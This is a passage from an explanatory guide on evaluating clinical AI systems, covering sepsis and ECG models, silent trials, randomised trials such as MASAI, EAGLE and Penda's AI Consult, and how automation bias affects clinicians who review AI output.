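The right measure depends on how the alert is used. If it adds patients to a list that a sepsis team reviews, it is reasonable to measure over the whole stay, for which Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts for each real case. If it interrupts a nurse who must act immediately, the four-hour figure of 24 to 69 alerts per case is closer to what the nurse will experience.

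### The pooled results and Epic's reply

Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the sepsis model, covering 922,754 encounters at 11 sites, and got an AUROC of 0.65. They rightly warn that an average is a poor guide to any one hospital when results vary this much. The pooled data also probably count many admissions twice, because two of the three studies come from Michigan and cover overlapping dates. For Kamran's study, Patel and colleagues used 0.62, although they could have used 0.87 or 0.47 from the same paper.

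In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic's spokesperson said that the review mostly covered first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system study of the current one. This is correct for sepsis, where all three pooled studies tested the first model, so the 0.65 is a poor guide to the second. That figure still mattered to many hospitals, because Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organizations were using the first model and 95 were using the second. Epic also agreed with the review's main recommendation, that hospitals should validate and customize these models locally.

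### What the checklists cover

Three checklists apply to studies like these. TRIPOD+AI covers the reporting of prediction models, and STARD-AI that of diagnostic accuracy studies. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge whether a prediction study is likely to be biased.

Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should define each input, including how and when staff measured it, and explain how they handled missing data. Developers should also say how users should handle an input that is poor or unavailable. STARD-AI extends an older checklist that covers missing and inconclusive results, and whether the people who set the reference standard knew the test's result. PROBAST+AI covers whether inputs would be available when the model is used and whether researchers handled missing values properly in the analysis.

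These items concern the inputs a model was built to use, so a study can satisfy them without listing the evidence the model can never receive or testing what happens when an input becomes unavailable. Dutta and colleagues, who followed TRIPOD+AI, report that they assumed patients were breathing room air if the record did not mention oxygen, and left other missing values for the model to handle. They report its performance by sex, race, type of admission and type of hospital, but not by how much of the record was missing, so readers cannot tell whether the model is less accurate for patients with sparse records.

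A favourable bias rating can also miss problems. Using the original PROBAST, Patel and colleagues found no significant risk of bias in the three sepsis studies. That seems generous, because the first model used antibiotics as an input and one of the sepsis definitions in Kamran's study depends partly on antibiotics. Reviewers using PROBAST are supposed to check for this kind of overlap.

A hospital can fill these gaps in its own validation plan by attaching the input-scope statement, reporting results separately for patients whose important inputs were late or missing, and stating how many correct alerts came before a clinician's first order.

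## Trying the system on live patients

Past records are more complete and accurate than live data. By the time a hospital uses them for local validation, late laboratory results have arrived, staff have corrected mislabelled tracings and the final diagnosis is on file. In daily use, the software has to produce its output before any of that happens. A cautious hospital therefore runs it on live patients with the output hidden from clinicians, then lets a few of them use it under supervision, and only then tests in a randomised trial whether it helps.

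### Running a silent trial

A *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, runs a system on live patient data but hides its output from the clinicians treating those patients. A silent trial of the ECG software could work like this.

1. Connect the software to the emergency department's live ECG feed and send its output to a database that the treating staff cannot open.
2. For every tracing, log when it arrived, whether it was complete, whether the software returned an answer and which version of the software was running.
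3. Save each answer at the moment a doctor would have seen it, so that later corrections to the record cannot change it.
4. Wait for the diagnoses and compare them with the saved answers. As in local validation, scan some unflagged patients too.
5. Ask two clinicians to read the full chart whenever the software and the diagnosis disagree. They should record whether the tracing was faulty, the software misread it, the decisive evidence lay outside the tracing, or the diagnosis itself was wrong.
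6. Compare the results with pass and stop rules written before the trial began.

The pass rule largely determines how long the trial lasts. Suppose the hospital requires the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 70%. If the software flags 80 of 100 patients with heart failure, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%, and the software passes. If it flags 24 of 30, the sensitivity is still 80%, but the interval starts at 63% and the software fails. When one breathless patient in ten has heart failure, the trial needs about 1,000 patients to find 100 cases. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations* advises that the supplier, an independent evaluator and the hospital draw up such plans together.

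The stop rules should also cover what happens when the system's output suggests that a patient is in danger. The man whose ECG EchoNext rated as high risk was already at home when his hospital called him back, and in a strictly silent trial nobody would have called. A hospital can ask a doctor outside the treating team to check the most alarming outputs each day and intervene when a patient seems to be in danger. Each intervention makes the trial slightly less silent, so the doctor should record it.

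Hospitals have little agreed guidance on silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review, led by Lana Tikhomirov, which found that researchers varied greatly in how they ran these trials and what they measured. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review from 2026, reached much the same conclusion. Some hospitals still use silent trials to make practical decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a British hospital trust ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode and used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety case.

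### A model that failed on live scans

In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, have a blockage that needs surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, on the first images from the silent trial.

The researchers compared the two sets of images and found that the new patients had a different spread of ages, the split between left and right blocked kidneys had shifted, and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial images. Testing on further sets matters because a correction may work only on the images that exposed the fault.

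The model harmed no child while it was performing at chance, which is the main argument for hiding its output. The 0.85 to 0.91 still needs some caution. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if the child had surgery, and they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. The model also read each scan separately, so it could not use changes between scans. The researchers accepted that limit to get a quick tool that a clinician could use at the bedside.

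### Why a randomised trial has to follow

A silent trial cannot show how clinicians would react to the system. They might ignore a correct flag, act on a false one, or become less vigilant when the system raises none.

Clinicians usually first see the system's output in a small, closely supervised study. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage, lists what researchers should describe: who used the system, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and any changes to the software during the study. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, DECIDE-AI was built for products that developers keep changing while clinicians use them.

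A randomised trial then compares patients whose clinicians have the system with similar patients whose clinicians do not. Researchers often randomise the clinicians instead of the patients, because a doctor who learns something from the software with one patient may apply it to the next. Under CONSORT-AI, the guideline for reporting these trials, researchers should report the software version, the rules for including or excluding inputs, how they handled poor or unavailable inputs, how the output fed into decisions, and an analysis of the system's errors. The guideline covers only reporting, so a trial can follow it and still handle missing inputs badly. Compliance has also been poor. Olsen, in *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools*, describes an older review in which none of 41 trials met every item.

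Readers of a trial also need to check how it measured success. A *process measure* records what clinicians did, such as ordering a scan, making a diagnosis or writing a complete note, while a *patient outcome* is something that happened to the patient, such as death, a hospital admission or a cancer that screening missed. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2024), Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 trials and found that 81% reported a positive result on their main measure. Most of those measures concerned diagnostic yield or performance.

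### Mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Two radiologists still read the highest-scoring mammograms, and no woman's result came from the software alone, although epocrates calls the arrangement "AI-enabled single reading".

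*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the next two years. The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). An earlier analysis, cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), found 29% more cancers at screening with AI support. The rounded counts below are calculated from the published rates.

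| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The trial does not establish a reduction. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was not worse by more than 20%, and they did show that. Interim results had also shown 44% less screen-reading work, so the programme saved a great deal of radiologists' time without a detectable loss of safety.

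Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI-supported group had 65 more. Some were probably cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The sensitivity of 80.5% counts all of these extra cancers as successes. If only 355 of the cancers in the AI-supported group mattered, missing 82 of them would mean a sensitivity of 77%. Fewer cancers in that group at the next round would suggest that the software mostly brought diagnoses forward.

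False alarms were equally common in both groups, at about 15 per 1,000 women without cancer. Women in the AI-supported group had fewer aggressive and advanced interval cancers, but the trial did not show whether fewer of them will die of breast cancer.

The mammogram alone was enough here because radiologists also rely mainly on it to decide whom to recall. A recalled woman has more imaging and perhaps a biopsy before anyone diagnoses cancer, and a woman who isn't recalled is invited for screening again in a year or two. The trial provides little evidence about using the same software for a woman who comes to a clinic with a lump.

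### Two trials of ECG software

*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao, Rushlow and colleagues, 2021) describes the EAGLE trial, which tested a version of Attia and colleagues' ECG model for detecting weak pumping of the heart. The trial randomised 120 American primary care teams to see the model's results or continue as usual, and followed 22,641 adults who had an ECG in routine care and no earlier diagnosis of heart failure.

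| | With AI results | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| The same, among patients the model flagged | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Heart ultrasound, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Heart ultrasound, among patients the model flagged | 49.6% | 38.1% |

The software led to about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Half the flagged patients did not have a scan, even though their clinicians could see the flag. No silent trial could have predicted this shortfall. A diagnosis is a process measure, and the trial did not show that these patients lived longer or felt better, though drugs help many people with a weak left ventricle.

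The most likely harm from such software is false reassurance. If clinicians had trusted the absence of a flag, they would have scanned fewer unflagged patients. The model flagged 6% of patients, so the figures in the table imply that about 17% of unflagged patients had a scan in both groups. The clinicians seem to have acted on flags and drawn no conclusion from the absence of one. The hospital in the invented example could use its own ECG software the same way. One channel was enough for this use because the ultrasound supplied the missing evidence for patients who had one, and a false alarm usually led to nothing worse than a scan.

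Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured deaths in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a trial of 15,965 patients and 39 physicians in Taiwan. Software read hospital patients' ECGs and alerted physicians to those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference of about 7 deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99.

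This is a patient outcome, which is rare for a system that reads a single channel. But the confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and nobody knows exactly how the alerts saved lives. The benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care when their physicians had the alert. Cardiac deaths in this group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but the confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from 44% to 99%, so its size is very uncertain.

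The alert flagged a patient, and the physician had to find out what was wrong. The patient was already in hospital, with staff, monitors and laboratory tests at hand. The same alert might achieve much less in a clinic that can only offer another appointment.

### Eye screening without a doctor reading the image

People with diabetes need regular checks for retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. IDx-DR, now sold in the United States as LumineticsCore, analyzes photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor looking at them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people at ten American primary care sites. Its sensitivity for more than mild disease was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. It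 could give a result for 96.1% of participants.

The expert graders who set the reference standard had more information than the software. They used wider photographs of the retina and a scan that shows swelling beneath its surface, so the trial could count cases that ordinary photographs do not reveal.

Retinopathy suits a system that uses a single kind of data because doctors grade it largely by what they can see on the retina. Follow-up care makes up for much of what the software cannot assess. Patients with a positive result or an unreadable photograph go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result return for their next check. But a negative result applies only to diabetic eye disease. Someone with failing sight still needs an eye examination, because the cause could be glaucoma or another condition the software does not check for.

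Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested whether having the software in the clinic got more patients screened. Their trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 to a software check at their diabetes clinic or to referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the software group completed the check within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Because most referred patients went unchecked, software that misses about one case in eight could still find far more disease than referral. But completing a check is a process measure, and the trial was much too small to show whether the software saves anyone's sight.

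These results come from one product. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software for eye images, found no peer-reviewed evidence for 19% of the devices, and only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer.

### A conversational system in a Boston clinic

Language models have had far less testing in clinics. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used data from real patients. Simulated consultations, such as those in Google's video study, come closer to practice, but actors play the patients.

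*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that takes a patient's history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. One hundred patients at a Boston primary care practice used it up to five days before an urgent appointment. Each patient's clinician then received the conversation and a summary. AMIE could not see medical records or examine patients.

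The safety arrangements were unusually thorough. A physician watched every conversation live and had to stop it if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the system, might come to clinical harm or asked to stop. After ten patients, the researchers paused to review everything. Halfway through the study, they switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model because its replies had become slow. Researchers following DECIDE-AI should report changes like this.

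No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but with 100 patients that is compatible with a true stoppage rate of up to about 3%. Supervisors spoke to patients three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. It also excluded patients whom clinic staff had already judged to need emergency care, so it did not test whether AMIE would recognize an emergency.

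AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients (90%), and its top suggestion was right for 55 (56%). The reference standard somewhat inflates the 90%. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list first. The reviewers who took the diagnosis from the chart did not see AMIE's output, but that could not remove its influence on what the clinicians had written. Accuracy was a little lower among the 46 patients with a test-confirmed diagnosis, but the difference was not significant.

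Physicians who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE suggested broader investigations partly because it lacked the patient's record and examination, which seems likely. The clinicians also had AMIE's conversation with the patient to work from, so the comparison cannot show how they would have done without it.

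AMIE's confidence was a poor indicator of missing evidence because it rose as each conversation went on, whether or not AMIE was moving toward the right diagnosis.

Clinicians who had read the material completed 44 surveys. They called it helpful in 75% of the surveys and somewhat harmful in one, and in 57% they said that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. These are process measures from a study with no comparison group. They justify a larger trial but don't provide an estimate of AMIE's effect on patients' health.

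### A language model that checks notes in Kenya

That larger kind of trial exists for another system, Penda Health's AI Consult. Penda runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years' training, see most patients on their own. AI Consult sends an officer's typed notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. These appear automatically, and the officer can ignore them.

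*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool in the first two rows of the table, and one above 1 favours it in the others.

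| Measure | Type | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | Patient outcome | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | Patient outcome | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the note | Process | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the note | Process | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Comprehensive note | Process | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |

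The tool improved the notes but did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. Before adjustment, treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%). Adjusting for the clinic and the officer reverses the direction. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to come back, comparing the raw totals is unfair. Neither the raw nor the adjusted comparison shows a reliable difference, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

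The improvement in the notes may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. Six family physicians then judged whether the recorded diagnosis and plan were appropriate. If an officer forgets to listen to a child's chest, the tool can still produce a sensible diagnosis from the symptoms she typed, and a physician who reads only the note, and so lacks the same evidence, may rate it highly. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, which Agweyu and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern with an almost identical tool. Officers who had the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, but there was no significant difference in whether patients later reported feeling better.

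The tool can sometimes lead a clinical officer to evidence that it cannot collect itself. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining a baby, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She credits the tool with helping her find something she "would have missed on any other day", but the diagnosis still depended on her listening because GPT-4o had no access to the heart sounds. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens, and the trial found no overall difference in the detection of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition.

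The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the physicians thought the officers' decision was justified in only 28%. Outcomes may have stayed the same despite good alerts partly because officers ignored advice. The review did not examine green signals, so it does not show how often the tool failed to flag a serious problem.

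The reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only comments on notes. Later simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

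## Arranging human review that can catch the errors

In most of these trials, a clinician could correct the software's mistakes before they affected the patient. How well that works depends on what the clinician knows, because a reviewer who sees only the software's inputs cannot supply evidence missing from them. A cardiologist who checks the ECG software's output by reading the same tracing may notice that the software misread it, but she cannot learn from the tracing that the breathless woman's legs are swollen.

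A hospital planning a review should decide what the reviewer will see, whether they see it before or after the software's answer, how long they have for each case and whether they can overrule the software. For the ECG software, the emergency doctor could examine the patient, write down his own estimate of her risk and then look at the output, and he could order a scan whatever the output shows. Alternatively, a cardiologist in another building could confirm 60 outputs an hour from the tracings alone. Both arrangements count as human review, but only the emergency doctor could correct the result for this woman.

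### What a review is worth

Reviewers sometimes overturn correct answers, so a review can do harm as well as good. Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct answers that she wrongly overturns. The net gain in correct answers per case is

*e*·*c* − (1 − *e*)·*w*

Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but overturns 2% of the correct answers. She corrects 20 cases and introduces 19 new errors, for a net gain of one correct answer. At three minutes a case, the hospital pays for 50 hours of review.

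The review does more good than harm only if the ratio *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 19 in this example. If the vendor improves the software so that it makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the ratio must be greater than 49. The same reviewer would then correct 8 errors and overturn about 20 correct answers, so a review that used to do as much good as harm would make the results worse.

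The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but often they are not. If all 20 corrected errors were missed cases of heart failure and each of the 19 wrong reversals led only to an unnecessary scan, the review would be well worthwhile.

The value of *c* also depends on why the system was wrong. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors are visible in the inputs and 30 come from missing evidence. In the table below, both reviewers catch 40% of the visible errors and overturn 2% of the correct answers. The second reviewer has examined the patient, and so also catches 60% of the errors that come from missing evidence.

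| Reviewer | Visible errors corrected | Missing-evidence errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the inputs | 8 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 19 | −11 |
| Has also examined the patient | 8 of 20 | 18 of 30 | 19 | +7 |

To estimate these shares, a hospital has to save the system's unedited answer and the reviewer's decision, then compare both with a reference standard in a random sample of cases. Checking only the cases where the reviewer disagreed with the system would miss every error the reviewer accepted.

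### Why extra information may not help

A reviewer who has the missing evidence still has to combine it with the system's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 radiologists do this. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the clinical history added, with an AI model's probabilities added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray. Five experienced chest radiologists, who had the X-ray and the history, supplied the reference standard.

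The AI's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's estimate with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked. Giving the radiologists the patient's history reduced their average error by 4.0%. Giving them the AI's probabilities moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and fell when the probability was in the middle of the range.

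Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

A radiologist who combined the two correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would use the likelihood ratio that applies given what she has already seen. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. With *b* at 0.26, a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 8 multiplies a radiologist's odds by only about 1.7. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting *automation neglect*.

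The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is the mistake described earlier for swollen legs and the ECG. It does more damage than automation neglect because counting the same evidence twice can shift a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, whereas giving the AI too little weight only makes a correct shift too small.

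In an invented example, a radiologist puts the risk of a finding at 3% and would act at 5%. Taken alone, the AI's score has a likelihood ratio of 10. But the score mostly reflects a shadow she has already considered, so the correct ratio given her own reading is 0.8, which would lower the risk to 2.4%. If she treats the score as new evidence, even with a weight of 0.26, her estimate rises to 5.3% and she acts.

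These errors may be larger or smaller in a hospital. The AI was a research model from 2019, the main results cover two broad types of finding, and the radiologists had seen only 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started. The reference standard was also expert opinion, and those experts could have missed the same things as the radiologists. Almost half of the radiologists (48%) did improve with the AI, but the experiment shows that a hospital can't assume a doctor with more information and a better tool will outperform either the doctor or the tool alone.

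### When reviewers follow the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over evidence that contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

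| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the system's suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated and that the study's figures do not transfer directly to practice. Users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases. They might check less closely if it was wrong in only 2% of cases, and could then miss a larger share of its errors.

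A missing flag can mislead as well. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity was 71%, but fell to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This matters for the ECG software because its most dangerous errors are failures to flag patients.

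These results seem to contradict Agarwal's finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. One possible reason is that Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability, while Dratsch's saw a definite category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. The studies also measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues estimated an average weight over all cases, and a doctor who underuses good advice on average can still follow some bad advice. A hospital therefore has to measure *c* and *w* separately, since urging reviewers to trust the system less may raise both.

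Reviewers' behaviour also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Overall, they agreed with 97% of its negative results.

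The fall in rejection rates could mean that the radiologists had learned when the software was right, or that they had stopped checking carefully. Distinguishing the two requires an independent diagnosis for a sample of the accepted results. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled over the same period, though diagnostic speed stayed stable and patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results and others almost none, so for some patients the quality of the review may depend mainly on who is on duty.

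### Faulty advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult GPT-4o while working through six invented cases. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model. The group with the faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the model.

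An on-screen warning may help reviewers catch errors in AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't see this information, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

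Three other language models produced the ratings behind the traffic light. They could detect an error that researchers had planted in one model's advice. They would be much less likely to detect an error caused by a fact missing from the case, because none of them would have that fact either. The light could then be green for the wrong reason, as in the false agreement that Zhu and colleagues found among copies of a model.

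The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared physicians who had advice on radiology cases with physicians who had none. Accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with a model's standard answer and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither difference was statistically significant. A list gives the reviewer more diagnoses to consider without showing which one to check.

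*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials in this field use fixed written cases. The physician and the model have the same text, and there is no patient to question or examine. Such trials can show how often a physician catches a mistake in reasoning, but not whether the physician would notice that nobody had asked the patient about chemotherapy.

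Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring about outright copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians whose patients had first used a chatbot with notes from ordinary consultations. A computer program could barely tell them apart, so it is unlikely that the physicians were pasting in the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also have been similar if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison did not test whether they would have caught its errors.

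### Errors that survive an edit

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have all the evidence they need. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a preprint on a trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomised 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model, and analysed 117 of them. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them.

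| Type of error in the drafts | Corrected | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 18 of 22 | 82% | 61% to 93% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 | 27% | 13% to 48% |

A clinician who has just seen the patient may notice an unsupported statement, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can be harder to spot because it can still read naturally. If a model expands "MS" to "multiple sclerosis" when the doctor meant "mitral stenosis" (a narrowed heart valve), the sentence is still fluent, and the reviewer has to remember what the original note meant to catch the error.

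The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records, so the missed errors were mostly minor. But a manager who knew only that clinicians had edited 83% of the drafts would not have known that they missed most of the wrong expansions.

Editing can also remove correct material. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, by Song, Park and colleagues, six emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital wrote notes for 50 cases with and without a language model's help. Raters scored the completeness of the notes written without the model at 4.03 out of 5, the model's unedited drafts at 4.34 and the edited versions at 4.23, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. The drop after editing is small, and the physicians may have cut details they thought unnecessary.

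Approval rates are also a poor measure of safety. Imperial College London reports that 12 doctors reviewed hospital discharge summaries without knowing who had written them. They approved 92% of the AI-generated summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. This is good evidence that doctors find the AI's summaries acceptable, but weaker evidence that the summaries are correct, because doctors can approve a summary after missing a plausible error.

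Before launch, a hospital can measure *c* directly by giving reviewers past cases with planted errors. Some errors should be visible in the inputs, and others should be detectable only by opening another part of the record or asking a question, because reviewers who catch the first kind may miss all of the second.

### Judging before seeing the output

A simple defence against automation bias is to have the clinician record a judgement before the software shows its answer. The answer then can't influence her examination of the patient, and the hospital has a record of what she thought before seeing it. The main drawback is the extra time, since she has to work through every case fully. This method also can't be used with software that decides which scans a radiologist reads first.

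In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the model's analysis first, and others gave their own answers first and could then revise them. In both groups, the model also compared its reasoning with the physician's.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
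| Physicians before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Physicians who went first, after revising their answers | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. This counts against making clinicians go first. However, the trial's conditions favoured seeing the AI first, because the AI was usually right and physicians who relied on it more therefore did better. The trial included no cases with planted errors or missing evidence, where an independent first judgement should help most.

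Having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's answer can become a formality if they type a quick guess just to see it. A hospital can check for this by comparing the accuracy of these first judgements with the same clinicians' accuracy when no software is available.

### Using the software as a second reader

The software can instead check the clinician's finished work and alert the clinician only when its answer differs. In Everett's trial, the physicians who answered first then improved their scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12, with the rest unchanged. In the formula's terms, the AI was the reviewer, and its corrections outnumbered its harmful reversals by about four to one. These figures slightly overstate the AI's benefit, because some physicians might have improved their answers on a second look without any help.

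A second reader is most useful if it has not seen the first reader's answer. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when it already had the physician's answers. The AI seems to have drawn on what the physician wrote, although it was designed to analyze cases independently. The hospital can prevent this by running the software before entering the clinician's answer and saving the result for comparison.

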